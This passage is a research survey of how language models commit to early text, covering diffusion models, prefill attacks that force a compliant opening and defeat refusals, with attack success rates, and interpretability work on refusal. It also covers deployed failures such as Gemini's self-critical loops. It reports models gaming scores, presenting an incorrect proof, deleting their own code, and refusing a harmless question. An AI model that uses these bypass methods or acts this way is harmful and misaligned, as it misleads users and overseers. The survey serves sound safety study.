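Autoregressive models always write from left to right, so experiments on them can't show whether an effect comes from that order or from having text already in place. Diffusion language models make it possible to separate the two, because they can write the end of an answer before the beginning. A typical one starts with a row of blanks. On each pass, it predicts a token for every blank, and a program fills in the predictions with the highest confidence. In the standard versions, a filled blank never changes.

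Diffusion models also have forks. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026) took the 1% of positions where a diffusion model was least certain and tried the model's five most likely tokens at each. The choice of token led to at least two outcomes with different meanings at 44% of these positions on school mathematics and 79% on competition mathematics.

Resampling experiments also show lock-in. In *The Answer Is Not the State*, Liao and Li (2026) gave three diffusion models 150 multiple-choice questions without the facts needed to answer them. They supplied the facts on pass 20 of 32. On pass 24, they blanked out either the answer alone or both the answer and the reasoning, and let the model fill them in again.

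| Change on pass 24 | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 41.3% |
| Blank out the answer | 55.6% |
| Blank out the answer and the reasoning | 96.7% |

The model could see the facts each time, but its old reasoning often led it back to its old answer. Blanking out both parts without supplying the facts gave only 33.6%, so a second attempt didn't help by itself. Liao and Li also replaced the reasoning with reasoning from a run that had received the opposite evidence. This pulled the new answer towards the other run's answer, but shuffling the words of that reasoning removed the effect.

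When the models had to write a short answer instead of choosing an option, blanking out the reasoning as well raised exact matches from 8% to 54% in LLaDA and from 4% to 67% in its successor iLLaDA. In the third model, Dream, it made almost no difference (65% and 66%).

### Answers written before their reasons

Diffusion models can also settle an answer before writing the reasoning that leads up to it, though the finished response reads as ordinary reasoning followed by a conclusion. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, found this in 73.9% of LLaDA's responses to competition mathematics problems. The typical answer was in place after 23% of the generation process, and the typical reasoning token after 50%.

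On school mathematics, telling the program to think step by step raised the share of these responses from 15.9% to 24.5%. With the same instruction, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 83.2% when Yeom and colleagues let the program fill only blanks near the leftmost one.

To test whether answering early itself causes mistakes, the researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a single blank reserved for the answer, and kept it empty for about half of the generation process. As a comparison, they held back one reasoning token for the same time. Delaying the answer gave higher accuracy, by 2.5 percentage points in LLaDA-8B, 2.2 in LLaDA-1.5 and 13.9 in Dream. This is good evidence that an early answer can cause mistakes. But the reserved blank also made the models answer much earlier than they normally do, so the effect may differ in size in ordinary responses.

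Makarov, Xu and Kang (2026), in *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback*, traced every token that four diffusion models filled in. When the program could choose from a wide stretch of blanks, the order of filling affected accuracy on school mathematics much more than the number of blanks filled per pass. Filling from left to right instead of by confidence raised accuracy by 3 to 46 percentage points, while filling one blank per pass instead of several changed it by at most 2 points.

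Part of the damage occurred because the models sometimes placed the end-of-answer marker too early, and everything else then had to fit before it. This explained nearly all of the loss on school mathematics in two of the models.

The most harmful choices usually came when no prediction reached the required confidence and the program filled in the best one anyway. These forced choices made up 11% to 35% of all tokens but began 61% to 72% of the failures that left-to-right order avoided. Makarov and colleagues replayed failed answers, changing only the step where each first departed from left-to-right order. This repaired more answers than changing a similar earlier step.

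### Refusal in diffusion models

For harmful requests, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, separated the time at which text appears from its place in the answer. Before the first pass, they put a short compliant phrase or a short refusal at different places in a 128-token answer. The phrase was therefore always there first, but not always at the start. The table gives attack success rates:

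| Model | Supplied phrase | No phrase | Near the start | Halfway | Three quarters through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, safety-trained | Compliant | 1.3% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| Dream, safety-trained | Compliant | 1.9% | 74.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| LLaDA, base | Refusal | 86.3% | 7.7% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Dream, base | Refusal | 66.5% | 10.9% | 48.6% | 60.4% |

Wang and colleagues emphasize that text present early in generation affects safety wherever it is in the response. This is clear for LLaDA, but in Dream a phrase in the second half of the response had little effect. Position matters a great deal in both models, even though the phrase is always present from the start of generation. One possible reason is that a phrase three quarters of the way through the response leaves only about 30 tokens for a continuation.

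The models also came close to refusing in many answers that turned out harmful. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word was at some point the top prediction for one of the first 16 blanks, but the program filled in a refusal word only 4.1% of the time. This refusal signal lasted 7.4 passes on average, compared with 21.3 in safe answers. The fading signal may have caused the harmful answers, or it may have faded because the model was less inclined to refuse those requests from the start.

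### Is left-to-right writing the cause?

Lock-in doesn't require left-to-right writing, since diffusion models get locked in without it. Both autoregressive and diffusion models keep conditioning on text they have already written, and the usual decoding programs never change that text. Experiments by Liao and Li suggest that this retained text causes lock-in, at least in LLaDA and iLLaDA. Liao and Li also note that autoregressive models can have trouble revising an earlier position.

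The order of writing still affects what gets locked in. On mathematics problems, left-to-right order helps because the model writes its reasoning before its answer. On harmful requests, the same order always puts the opening words in place first, and those words have the most influence in Wang and colleagues' table. *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, by Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues, reports that the choice between autoregressive and diffusion generation plays a central role in refusals, separately from what a model has learned.

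The two kinds of model are hard to compare because they often differ in training as well as in writing order. Dream, the model whose old reasoning had almost no effect on its written answers, is an autoregressive model that its developers converted to diffusion. A better test would keep the model the same and let it change text it has already written. *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (2026) trains diffusion models to do this. Early edits could influence the rest of an unfinished answer, while later edits mostly changed only nearby text.

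## Measurements inside the model

Resampling can show where an answer becomes settled, but not how the earlier text settles it. To study how, researchers record and alter a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each token. Much of this work is on refusals, and it provides evidence about whether lock-in comes from safety training or from how models continue any text.

### Probes, patching and attention knockout

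A probe can show that activations contain some piece of information, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it by copying activations from one run into another, or adding a chosen pattern to them, and checking whether the output changes. Attention knockout stops some tokens from drawing on others. If 20% of a new token's attention goes to the first words of the answer, the knockout sets that share to zero and scales up the rest to total 100%.

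With fixed weights, the tokens so far determine every activation, so two runs with the same text have the same internal state. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) applies this to a game like twenty questions, in which a model is asked to pick a secret number and reveal it later. If the model names different numbers after identical text, it can't have picked one beforehand. A probe can therefore show what a given text leads a model towards, but not a hidden choice that differs between runs with the same text.

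### A forced opening seen from the inside

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, the independent researcher Alex Kwon forced small open models to begin their responses with a short compliant opening. This cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A probe for harmfulness scored the requests that the model now answered at 0.975 on average, compared with 0.966 for requests it had refused without the opening and 0.055 for harmless ones.

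The high score can't be a sign that the model resisted the attack internally. The probe used activations at the last token of the prompt, and a language model only draws on earlier tokens. If tᵢ is the token at position i and hᵢ the activations there, then

$$h_i=f(t_1,\dots,t_i)$$

The forced words come after the prompt, so they can't change this reading. The experiment does show that the model had strongly registered the harm before those words appeared.

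With a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of 70 requests and gave harmful answers to the other 29. The probe scored a refused request above an answered one 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. The harm signal therefore seems to affect refusals, but a strong opening overrides it.

Kwon next took the direction in the activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and added it while the model was answering. The aim was to find where the missing signal had to go:

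| Where the harm direction was added | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Whole window | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Start of the answer only | 9% |

The window covers the forced words and the next 18 tokens, and its first half ends only about seven tokens after the forced words. When Kwon left out the forced words and added the direction only to tokens that the model had generated, refusals stayed at or below 3%. The effect also depended on the opening. In one set of tests, the model went back to refusing in 86% of cases after a very short opening but in only 6% to 12% after a long, specific one.

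Several more dramatic results failed their controls. Replacing all the activations at the start of the answer brought refusals back to 100% whether the new activations came from a harmful or a harmless request, so any large disruption at that point was enough. Random directions of the same size as the harm direction restored 14% of refusals on average, compared with 48% for the harm direction in the same test, but individual random directions restored anywhere from 0% to 60%. An apparent collapse in the refusal signal at the first token, from 2.80 to 0.22, mostly reflected which words were there, since forcing the model to begin with an innocent fun fact gave an even lower value of −0.82.

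A broader intervention by Kwon worked better. Kwon calculated the average difference between the model's activations when it refused and when it complied, then added that difference over the first half of the window. On requests not used to calculate the difference, this raised refusals to 74%, while adding a random pattern of the same size restored none. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. Whatever makes the model refuse is therefore still available after the forced opening, but spread over many directions.

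Kwon ran the full set of tests on only two models, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. Kwon counted refusals using a list of phrases, although 45 of 48 non-refusals read from the smaller model were coherent harmful answers. The same opening was less effective on a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, which still refused 24% of requests. All of these results come from one author, and nobody has tested whether they hold in much larger models.

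### A refusal at the end of a sentence

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a flip, traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The researchers approximated part of the model with 30 million features, units that often respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or a harmful request. An attribution graph then shows which features contributed to a given token. Because the graph describes the approximation, the researchers tested its predictions by turning features up or down in the model itself.

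The user gave Claude a word puzzle that spelled out "bomb" and asked how to make what it spelled. Claude refuses a direct request from the first word of its response, but here it wrote the solution to the puzzle, began a sentence of instructions, and then refused in the next sentence.

| Text written so far | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Separate pathways favour parts of the word; no feature represents the whole |
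| The word "bomb" | Two features linked to harmful requests or refusals are at about 30% and 10% of their level for a direct request |
| "To make a bomb," | Features for making a bomb are at about 80% of that level; the chance of starting a refusal is about 5% |
| The next verb | About 30% of continuations avoid giving specifics |
| The first ingredient | Claude very probably continues the list until a comma or full stop |
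| The end of the sentence | Claude writes "However" and refuses |

Claude started to comply before it recognised the request. It assembled the word "bomb" from its letters without first representing what they spelled, and would have misspelled it about one time in ten. Even after writing the word, it did not connect it with the request for instructions. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated a feature for making a bomb at that point, at ten times the strength it later reached, Claude could refuse immediately.

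Claude recognized the request when it restated it in its own words. That text activated the features that lead to refusal, but it also left a sentence unfinished, and the most probable way to finish it was to continue with the instructions. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the delay in refusing to this pressure for grammatical coherence. This effect was strong but lasted only until the punctuation gave Claude a natural place to change direction.

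Claude was somewhat more likely to keep complying without punctuation, which supports the role of the sentence boundary. The internal evidence is less complete. Features that mark a new sentence helped to produce the word "However", but the effect of switching them off depended on the attention patterns. When the researchers held those patterns fixed, Claude mostly refused directly, without "However", but it kept complying when they let the patterns change. The crucial step therefore seems to depend on attention, which the graphs don't explain.

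This evidence comes from one prompt and one model, and Lindsey and colleagues chose the prompt because their method worked on it. They estimate that the graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The probabilities in the table are more reliable because they come from Claude itself and don't depend on the approximation.

The same pressure can keep a refusal going. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a prompt that spelled out the word differently and asked how to *detect* a bomb. Claude refused this harmless question and wrongly implied that the user wanted to create a bomb. Once it had written that it does not provide something, it had to name something forbidden to complete the sentence. When the researchers suppressed the features for refusing, the sentence correctly mentioned bomb detection instead. The graph didn't show why Claude began to refuse,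 and Anthropic presents the case as a preliminary result. But it matches the first case well. Whether a response opens by complying or refusing, the model may continue with something false or harmful because it fits the sentence.

### Answers that can be predicted before they appear

Some commitments are detectable in a model's activations well before they appear in the text. In about half of the rhyming poems that Lindsey and colleagues examined, features for possible rhyme words became active at the line break, before Claude began the line that would end with the rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) found a similar effect in question answering. In all 23 models tested, steering the activations towards a noun that starts with a consonant made the model write "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun.

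*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to long chains of thought from two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers predicted the final answer in three ways at each stage of the reasoning. The first method applied a probe to the model's activations. The second cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once. The third used another language model, which read the text so far and named an answer only if the reasoning had indicated one.

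On general-knowledge questions, the first two methods were accurate almost from the start, long before the reader could name the answer. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence in its answer was at least 90% throughout. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started close to chance and improved together, although some gap remained for GPT-OSS.

If an answer is predictable before the reasoning begins, mistakes in that reasoning can't have caused it. For many easy questions, then, the text follows a preference that the question produced. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, which may go too far, because a model could have a strong first guess and still use the text to check it. High confidence inside the model also doesn't mean that the answer is locked in. In one of their examples, the probe reached 90% for an answer based on an old version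 of Python. At step 38, the model identified the version specified in the question, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

Such reversals were uncommon on easy questions. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. Phrases that signal a change of mind were about half as frequent in the confident responses as in the others, but it is not yet known whether the phrase or the internal change comes first. Reconsiderations tended to follow a jump in the probe's prediction in DeepSeek-R1 on the easier questions, but to precede one in GPT-OSS. Both patterns depended heavily on how many steps the researchers looked ahead.

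Boppana and colleagues read answers but did not try to change them. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, read answers and also tried to change them, using the branching method of Bigelow and colleagues on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. One question was about a book sold at two different prices, and the correct answer was a 3% profit. To steer the model, the researchers computed the average difference in activations between 500 runs that reached this answer and 500 that did not, and added it to the model's activations.

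Steering worked fairly well until token 114, where the model wrote that it would now calculate the "loss". At that token, steering almost stopped working, and resampling showed the outcome shifting sharply to a 3% loss. Across the whole answer, steering succeeded more often at points where the model was more likely to reach the correct answer without it (a correlation of 0.57). This suggests that a locked-in outcome is hard to change by steering the model internally, as well as by resampling. However, this is a single worked example from a set of four, and steering that began later had fewer tokens left to affect.

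Zur and colleagues also trained a probe on ten algebra problems to predict the distribution of outcomes from Llama's activations at each token. Its error (KL divergence) was 0.11, compared with 0.19 for a probe that used another model's activations for the same text and 0.85 for always predicting the most common outcome. Most of the information was therefore also available in the other model's activations. The Llama probe's lower error may reflect something specific to Llama's processing, but the other model was also smaller and may have represented the mathematics less well.

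### Refusals that fade before the answer begins

Reasoning models have another boundary, between the chain of thought and the reply. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to estimate from a model's activations whether it would refuse, and tracked the probe's score through the reasoning. In several models that often gave harmful answers, the score rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which are a fixed marker that closes the reasoning. In safer models, the score dropped little or not at all at this marker, and in some it rose.

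The researchers then looked for attention heads that lowered the score at this point. Switching off the 3% of heads with the strongest effect cut the attack success rate below 10%. Before that, the two DeepSeek-distilled models they studied most closely had given harmful answers to about 32% of one set of direct requests. The heads therefore affect the model's behavior, not only the probe's output. But heads chosen for lowering refusals might also help the model answer harmless questions, and Yin and colleagues warn that such interventions can damage other abilities.

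It is less certain that the model still intended to refuse until the last moment. The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it may detect harmful subjects rather than an intention to refuse. Scores from Kwon's harm probe stayed high for requests that the model went on to answer. A high score during the reasoning might likewise mean only that the model had detected a harmful subject.

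Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found much earlier commitment in one of the same models, the DeepSeek-distilled Llama-8B. They sampled five chains of thought for each of 1,946 requests and five replies from each chain. In all four models tested, replies to a request varied less when they came from the same chain, so the reasoning helps determine whether a model refuses.

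To find where the outcome was determined, the researchers chose 32 requests per model for which different chains of thought led to opposite results, and resampled the continuation after each sentence. In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one request, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the sentence that led to refusal mentioned that somebody was asking. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose training included reasoning about safety rules, the outcome settled more gradually.

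The first sentence can settle the outcome even if a refusal probe detects it only at the end. If an early sentence leads the model to treat the request as an ordinary problem in its reasoning, the attention heads may respond to this when the model starts its reply. The two studies also used different requests, and Yamaguchi and colleagues chose those on which the chain of thought mattered most. Nobody has yet measured the probe score and the resampled outcome on the same chains, which would show whether the late drop in the score ever changes an outcome that was not yet settled.

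### General continuation or safety training?

A forced opening might work by switching off a mechanism that safety training created, or by making the model continue consistently with that opening, as it would with any other text. Both explanations are compatible with shallow alignment, in which safety training mainly changes the first few tokens.

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a contest between continuing text and refusing requests. They put the same compliant phrase either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's answer. Moving the phrase from the message to the answer raised the attack success rate in Llama-2-7B-Chat from zero to between 16% and 58% on three sets of requests. The researchers then switched off individual attention heads that patching had identified as important. They called a head a safety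 head if the attack succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if it succeeded less often.

Any head that affects the attack gets one of these two labels, depending on the direction of the effect, so the labels don't establish that a head specialises in continuing text. Researchers need to test a model without safety training to find out whether the pull towards continuation is general.

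Kwon did this with attention knockout. In the safety-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, stopping the early part of the answer from attending to the forced words raised refusals from 3% to 24%. Removing an equal amount of attention to other words left them at 1%, and doing the knockout later in the answer had almost no effect. Kwon then repeated the early knockout in base models:

| Model | Harmful content, no knockout | Attention to forced words removed | Equal attention removed elsewhere |
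|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, safety-trained | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The base models depended on the opening just as much, so safety training can't have created this dependence. But when the knockout made the harmful continuation less likely, the safety-trained model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did. Kwon also traced the opening's influence through the layers that process each token separately. That pathway made compliance more likely in both kinds of model, with no additional push against refusal in the safety-trained one.

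The evidence favours a general tendency to continue the existing text as the main cause of lock-in after a forced opening, with safety training supplying the behaviour that takes over when lock-in weakens. The Claude example fits this well because the refusal was ready before the sentence ended, and the same pressure to continue also prolonged a mistaken refusal. The drop in steering success in Zur and colleagues' arithmetic problem fits too, since that problem has nothing to do with safety. Yin and colleagues' attention heads are harder to explain this way. They suppress refusals at the end of the reasoning in some models but not others, which suggests that the details of training matter there.

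The attack still mostly worked after Kwon's knockout, with 76% of the harmful requests getting no refusal. The opening must therefore also influence the response in other ways, including through the first generated token, which the knockout can't affect. Kwon proposes training two matched versions of one model, one with shallow safety training and one with deeper safety training, and repeating the test on both. If the opening's hold on the response is general, the two versions should depend on the opening to a similar degree and differ mainly in how readily they refuse once that hold weakens.

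## Reports from deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far used small open models or text that researchers had planted. Reports from users and developers can show that similar failures happen in commercial products, but not how often, because people share the strangest answers rather than ordinary ones. The reports also rarely establish a cause, since outsiders can't read a commercial model's activations and often can't restart it from the middle of an answer.

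### Gemini's self-criticism

In the summer of 2025, users of Google's Gemini posted coding sessions in which the model's apologies escalated. PC Gamer described one from Reddit in which Gemini started out "cautiously optimistic" about fixing a bug and failed repeatedly. It then called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and, eventually, all possible and impossible universes, before writing "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

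Android Authority reported that Gemini gave a similar answer to a user who had asked it to merge some old files. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* describes a case from June in which Gemini wrote that it had made too many mistakes to be trusted and deleted the code files it had created. TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* quotes the same sentence about mistakes, so the two articles probably describe the same incident.

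On 7 August, Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, called the problem an "annoying infinite looping bug" and said the company was working on a fix. According to Windows Central, Google DeepMind told the news site Ars Technica that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that the company had already shipped updates to reduce it. That figure could cover all loops or only the self-critical ones. TechRadar noted that Google gave no further details.

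The exact repetition at the end of the Reddit answer matches the experiments well. Xu and colleagues found that a sentence becomes more probable with each copy, and by the tenth "I am a disgrace" the recent text contained little else. The escalation before it is harder to explain. The sentences differed only in their last few words, so each one could have made another like it more likely. But the conversation also contained a record of failed fixes, and a model that responded only to this record might also have apologised more and more. To separate the two explanations, someone at Google would have to delete the apologies, keep the failed fixes and resample.

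Claude models show a similar build-up. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic tracked directions in the model's activations that correspond to emotion words. In one run, the tool that executes the model's commands returned no output, and the model made 847 attempts to work around the problem. Activation along the "frustrated" direction peaked during the first dozen or so failures, while activation along the "desperate" direction rose gradually. The model also wrote code comments such as "# This is getting desperate". In another run, the model tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved. It settled on a trivial special case, went over it 56 times and presented an incorrect proof.

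Neither run was a strict repetition loop. With the broken tool, the model kept trying new and increasingly unusual workarounds, such as writing its output as file names. The tool's failures alone could explain the rising "desperate" signal, whatever the model had written about them. But Anthropic reports that such signals sometimes rose before undesirable behaviour, such as exploiting flaws in how a task was scored, so the build-up is worth watching even if the model's own words didn't cause it.

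### Corrections that fail

A model can contradict a mistake in its own text without fixing it. *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI*, a 2026 paper, quotes a model that was asked which river flows through Braunschweig, Germany. The model named the Oder, then wrote in the same sentence that the Oder does not flow through Braunschweig. The correct answer is the Oker. The paper compares this to the apostle Paul, who told the Corinthians that he had baptised only two of them and then remembered another household. If Paul was dictating, he could hear what he had said but couldn't take it back. The model may have drawn on information about the geography to correct itself, but it had also just written "however", which called for a contrast with the first half of the sentence.

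A longer version of this became popular in 2025. There is no seahorse emoji, but many people remember one, and several language models apparently responded as if it existed. When users asked ChatGPT for it, the model often wrote a different emoji, retracted it and tried again. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* quotes a sentence in which the model switches between yes and no several times. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, published an answer that repeatedly announces success, each time with another wrong animal.

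The developer Theia Vogel analysed the failure in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025). Vogel used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to activations from earlier layers, to see which tokens those activations would produce. In a passage quoted by the blog duncan.dev, Vogel suggests that models may have picked up the belief that a seahorse emoji exists from people, or generalised from the many other sea animals that have emoji. A proposal for a seahorse emoji was rejected in 2018.

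The false belief explains why a model says yes. The wrong emoji comes from the way a model chooses tokens, according to an explanation by Brian Huang that *Is there a seahorse emoji?* reproduces. The last layer produces a vector, and each token's score is the dot product of that vector with the token's own. Suppose the vectors had only three entries, for "sea", "horse" and "emoji". The model wants a seahorse emoji, so its vector is (1, 1, 1):

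| Token | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Seahorse emoji (doesn't exist) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |
| Pizza emoji | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

The best available tokens are the fish and horse emojis, so the model writes one of them. This choice happens after the last layer, and the model can detect the substitution only when it processes the emoji as part of its prefix.

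It is less clear why the answer then goes on for so long. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* quotes a user named van der Meulen, who hypothesizes that the model gets stuck in a cycle of failing and correcting. People often make a statement and then correct it, so a correction is the most likely continuation after a wrong emoji. This hypothesis is plausible but untested. The cycle wouldn't need self-reinforcement, because every attempt fails as long as the model keeps trying instead of concluding that the emoji doesn't exist. Similarly, in the mazes of Pipis and colleagues, a model came back to the same junction and made the same choice.

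Gemini and Meta AI answered the question correctly in heise online's test. But both had information about the blog post on the phenomenon, so they may have repeated a published answer.

### Answer thrashing

The case with the best internal evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, although it occurred in training and not in public use. While calculating the area of a triangle, the model correctly worked out 24, gave the answer as 48, noticed the mistake and repeated it. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", then derived 24 again but still put 48 in the final answer box. Anthropic calls this behavior "answer thrashing" and had also seen it in Claude Opus 4.5.

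Anthropic often found thrashing on problems where the training data contained a wrong answer. In this case, the label was 48, so the training program gave the model a higher reward for 48 than for 24, and the model learned to write 48 on this problem whatever its reasoning led to. An attribution graph supported this explanation by tracing the answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. The model had written nothing at that point, so its own text can't have caused the pull towards 48.

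The repetition doesn't require feedback either. If this learned pull gave 48 a probability of 0.8 every time the model stated its answer, regardless of what it wrote before, the model would write 48 five times in a row in about a third of its attempts. Each 48 in the prefix may also make the next one more likely, as with repeated sentences. Anthropic could test this by changing the earlier 48s to 24 and resampling.

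In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, Anthropic reports thrashing during training too, including on variable names in code, which have no answer label that could be wrong. Anthropic now thinks that memorised sequences in general can cause the behaviour. *Answer Thrashing*, an online summary of the card, describes the card's two examples. In one, the model kept writing 81.0 milliwatts instead of the intended 405 or 810. In the other, it kept replacing the intended variable name with a similar one.

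Anthropic reports that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of Mythos Preview's transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6's training, which would put Opus 4.6 at around 0.03%. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the user the right answer, but it sometimes gave up and returned an empty answer. Anthropic saw no distressed thrashing of this kind in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6, and expects it to be rare outside training for both models.

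Some of the model's text during thrashing reads as panic, and Anthropic found a matching feature in Opus 4.6. But that feature was active in about 0.5% of training episodes, far more than the estimated share with thrashing, and often appeared in long reasoning that showed no distress. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic averaged the activations over 40 cases. Activation along directions for negative emotions such as outrage jumped at the first wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing and fell when the model recovered. Because the jump came only at the first mistake, these activations are unlikely to have caused it, though they could have helped prolong the thrashing.

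Unlike many of Tsui's models, a thrashing model checks its output and finds the error every time, but finding the error doesn't make the wrong token less likely.

### The withdrawal of prefilling

Anthropic's earlier guide to prefilling also recommended starting the answer with a character's name in brackets to keep Claude in that role during long conversations. This technique uses lock-in for a good purpose. Prefilling was unavailable with extended thinking, Claude's reasoning mode, even before Anthropic withdrew it with the 4.6 models.

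Anthropic says it withdrew prefilling because newer models are intelligent enough, and follow instructions well enough, to do most of what prefilling was used for without it. The change also blocks the forced openings that make many models answer harmful requests, but Anthropic doesn't give this as a reason in its guide. The restriction also applies on at least one other company's platform. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, the developer cormierjohn reports trying to prefill Claude Opus 4.7 on the data platform Databricks and getting an error because the conversation didn't end with a user message.

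Preventing users from prefilling the start of a model's response doesn't change how the model reacts to a prefill. Anthropic still measures this reaction internally, and found that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, although Sonnet 5 improved on most other measures of alignment.

Developers also used prefilling to resume an answer that had been cut off, for example by a lost connection. Anthropic now tells them to put the end of the interrupted answer in a new user message and ask Claude to continue, or to send the request again. Moving the earlier text to the user's message may reduce its influence, since Tsui, and separately Deng and colleagues, found in experiments that the same words had less influence there than in the model's own answer. But they didn't present the text in the user's message as the model's own unfinished work, so the effect on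 resumed answers could be smaller.

### Answers stopped partway through

Some answers break off because a separate classifier has stopped them, which can look to a user as if the model flipped from complying to refusing. A screenshot of an answer that turns into a refusal is therefore weak evidence of a flip inside the model. The software that receives the answer can distinguish the two cases. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's intervention comes with a special stop code, while a refusal written by Claude arrives as ordinary text.

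After such a stop, Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it, or to clear the whole conversation. Otherwise, the refusals will continue. The text that triggered the classifier is still in the conversation, and the classifier can react to it again. This is a simpler explanation than self-reinforcement, which the repeated refusals resemble.

Developers can also have another Claude model take over. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, what happens to the unfinished answer then depends on how they receive it. In streaming, the user's program gets the answer piece by piece as the model writes it.

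| Situation | What happens to the unfinished answer |
|---|---|
| No other model takes over | The developer should discard it |
| Another model takes over, with streaming | The new model continues from its text |
| Another model takes over, without streaming | The new model starts again without it |

With streaming, the new model continues from a prefix that a different model wrote, without that model's reasoning. Peng and colleagues found that models became less safe when they continued from a less safe model's reasoning, and forced openings have a similar effect. Streaming may still not make these answers less safe, because the unfinished text may be harmless and the new model may have its own classifiers. A developer could measure the difference by sending the same requests with and without streaming.

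AWS, Amazon's cloud service, makes an exception to the ban on prefilling, which means supplying the opening of a model's answer. Developers who retry a refused request with a new model can include the unfinished answer, and the new model continues from it. AWS's example uses Claude Opus 4.8, which rejects prefilling in ordinary requests. The exception applies only if the retry comes within five minutes and the rest of the request matches the original.

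If the developer has turned on automatic fallback, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the new model for about an hour after a switch. A user might then notice a lasting change in tone or willingness to help and attribute it to the earlier refusal, even though a different model is writing the answers. Each response includes the name of the model that wrote it, so anyone reporting a sudden change of behaviour should check that name first.

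## Training trials that teach models to recover

Scheduled sampling, a technique from 2015, tries to prepare models for their own mistakes by replacing some of the human-written tokens in a training prefix with tokens the model picked. This gives the model practice continuing from its own tokens, but it still has to predict the human's next token, so it learns to carry on after a mistake without correcting it. For example, if a person wrote "Canberra, an inland city" and the model's "Sydney" replaces "Canberra", training makes the model more likely to follow "Sydney" with "an inland city".

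In 2023, Chris Cundy and Stefano Ermon gave models a way to undo mistakes, a backspace token that deletes the previous token. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* that because a model can use this token any number of times, the method is hard to combine with the usual later stages of training. Newer methods work with pieces of text larger than a single token.

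### Refusing after a harmful start

Qi and colleagues tried to correct shallow alignment with what they call safety recovery examples. Each example contains a harmful request, the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal, which can begin in the middle of a sentence. The model is trained only on the refusal, so the harmful words don't become more likely. Half of the time the harmful start is left out, so the model also practices ordinary refusals.

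They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these examples, mixed with harmless requests and the model's original answers to them:

| Forced tokens | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training reduced helpfulness only slightly. A judge preferred the model's answers to an older model's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. But the forced openings tested were all within the range of lengths used in training. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same model with harmful starts of exactly 50 tokens, the attack success rate was 3.8% for openings of 25 tokens and 20.9% for openings of 100.

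### A token that discards the answer

When a model trained on recovery examples corrects itself, the user still sees the harmful start of its response. Zhang and colleagues instead added a reset token to the model's vocabulary. When the model writes this token, the program shows the user only the text that follows. The earlier text stays in the model's context, and the researchers think this can help the model write a safer second answer.

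Training has two stages. The first uses requests that come with both a safe and an unsafe answer. A classifier checks starts of random length from the unsafe answer until it finds one that is already unsafe. The model then learns to follow that start with the reset token and the safe answer. This stage had little effect by itself, and the models hardly ever reset afterwards. The second stage uses direct preference optimisation with two kinds of pairs:

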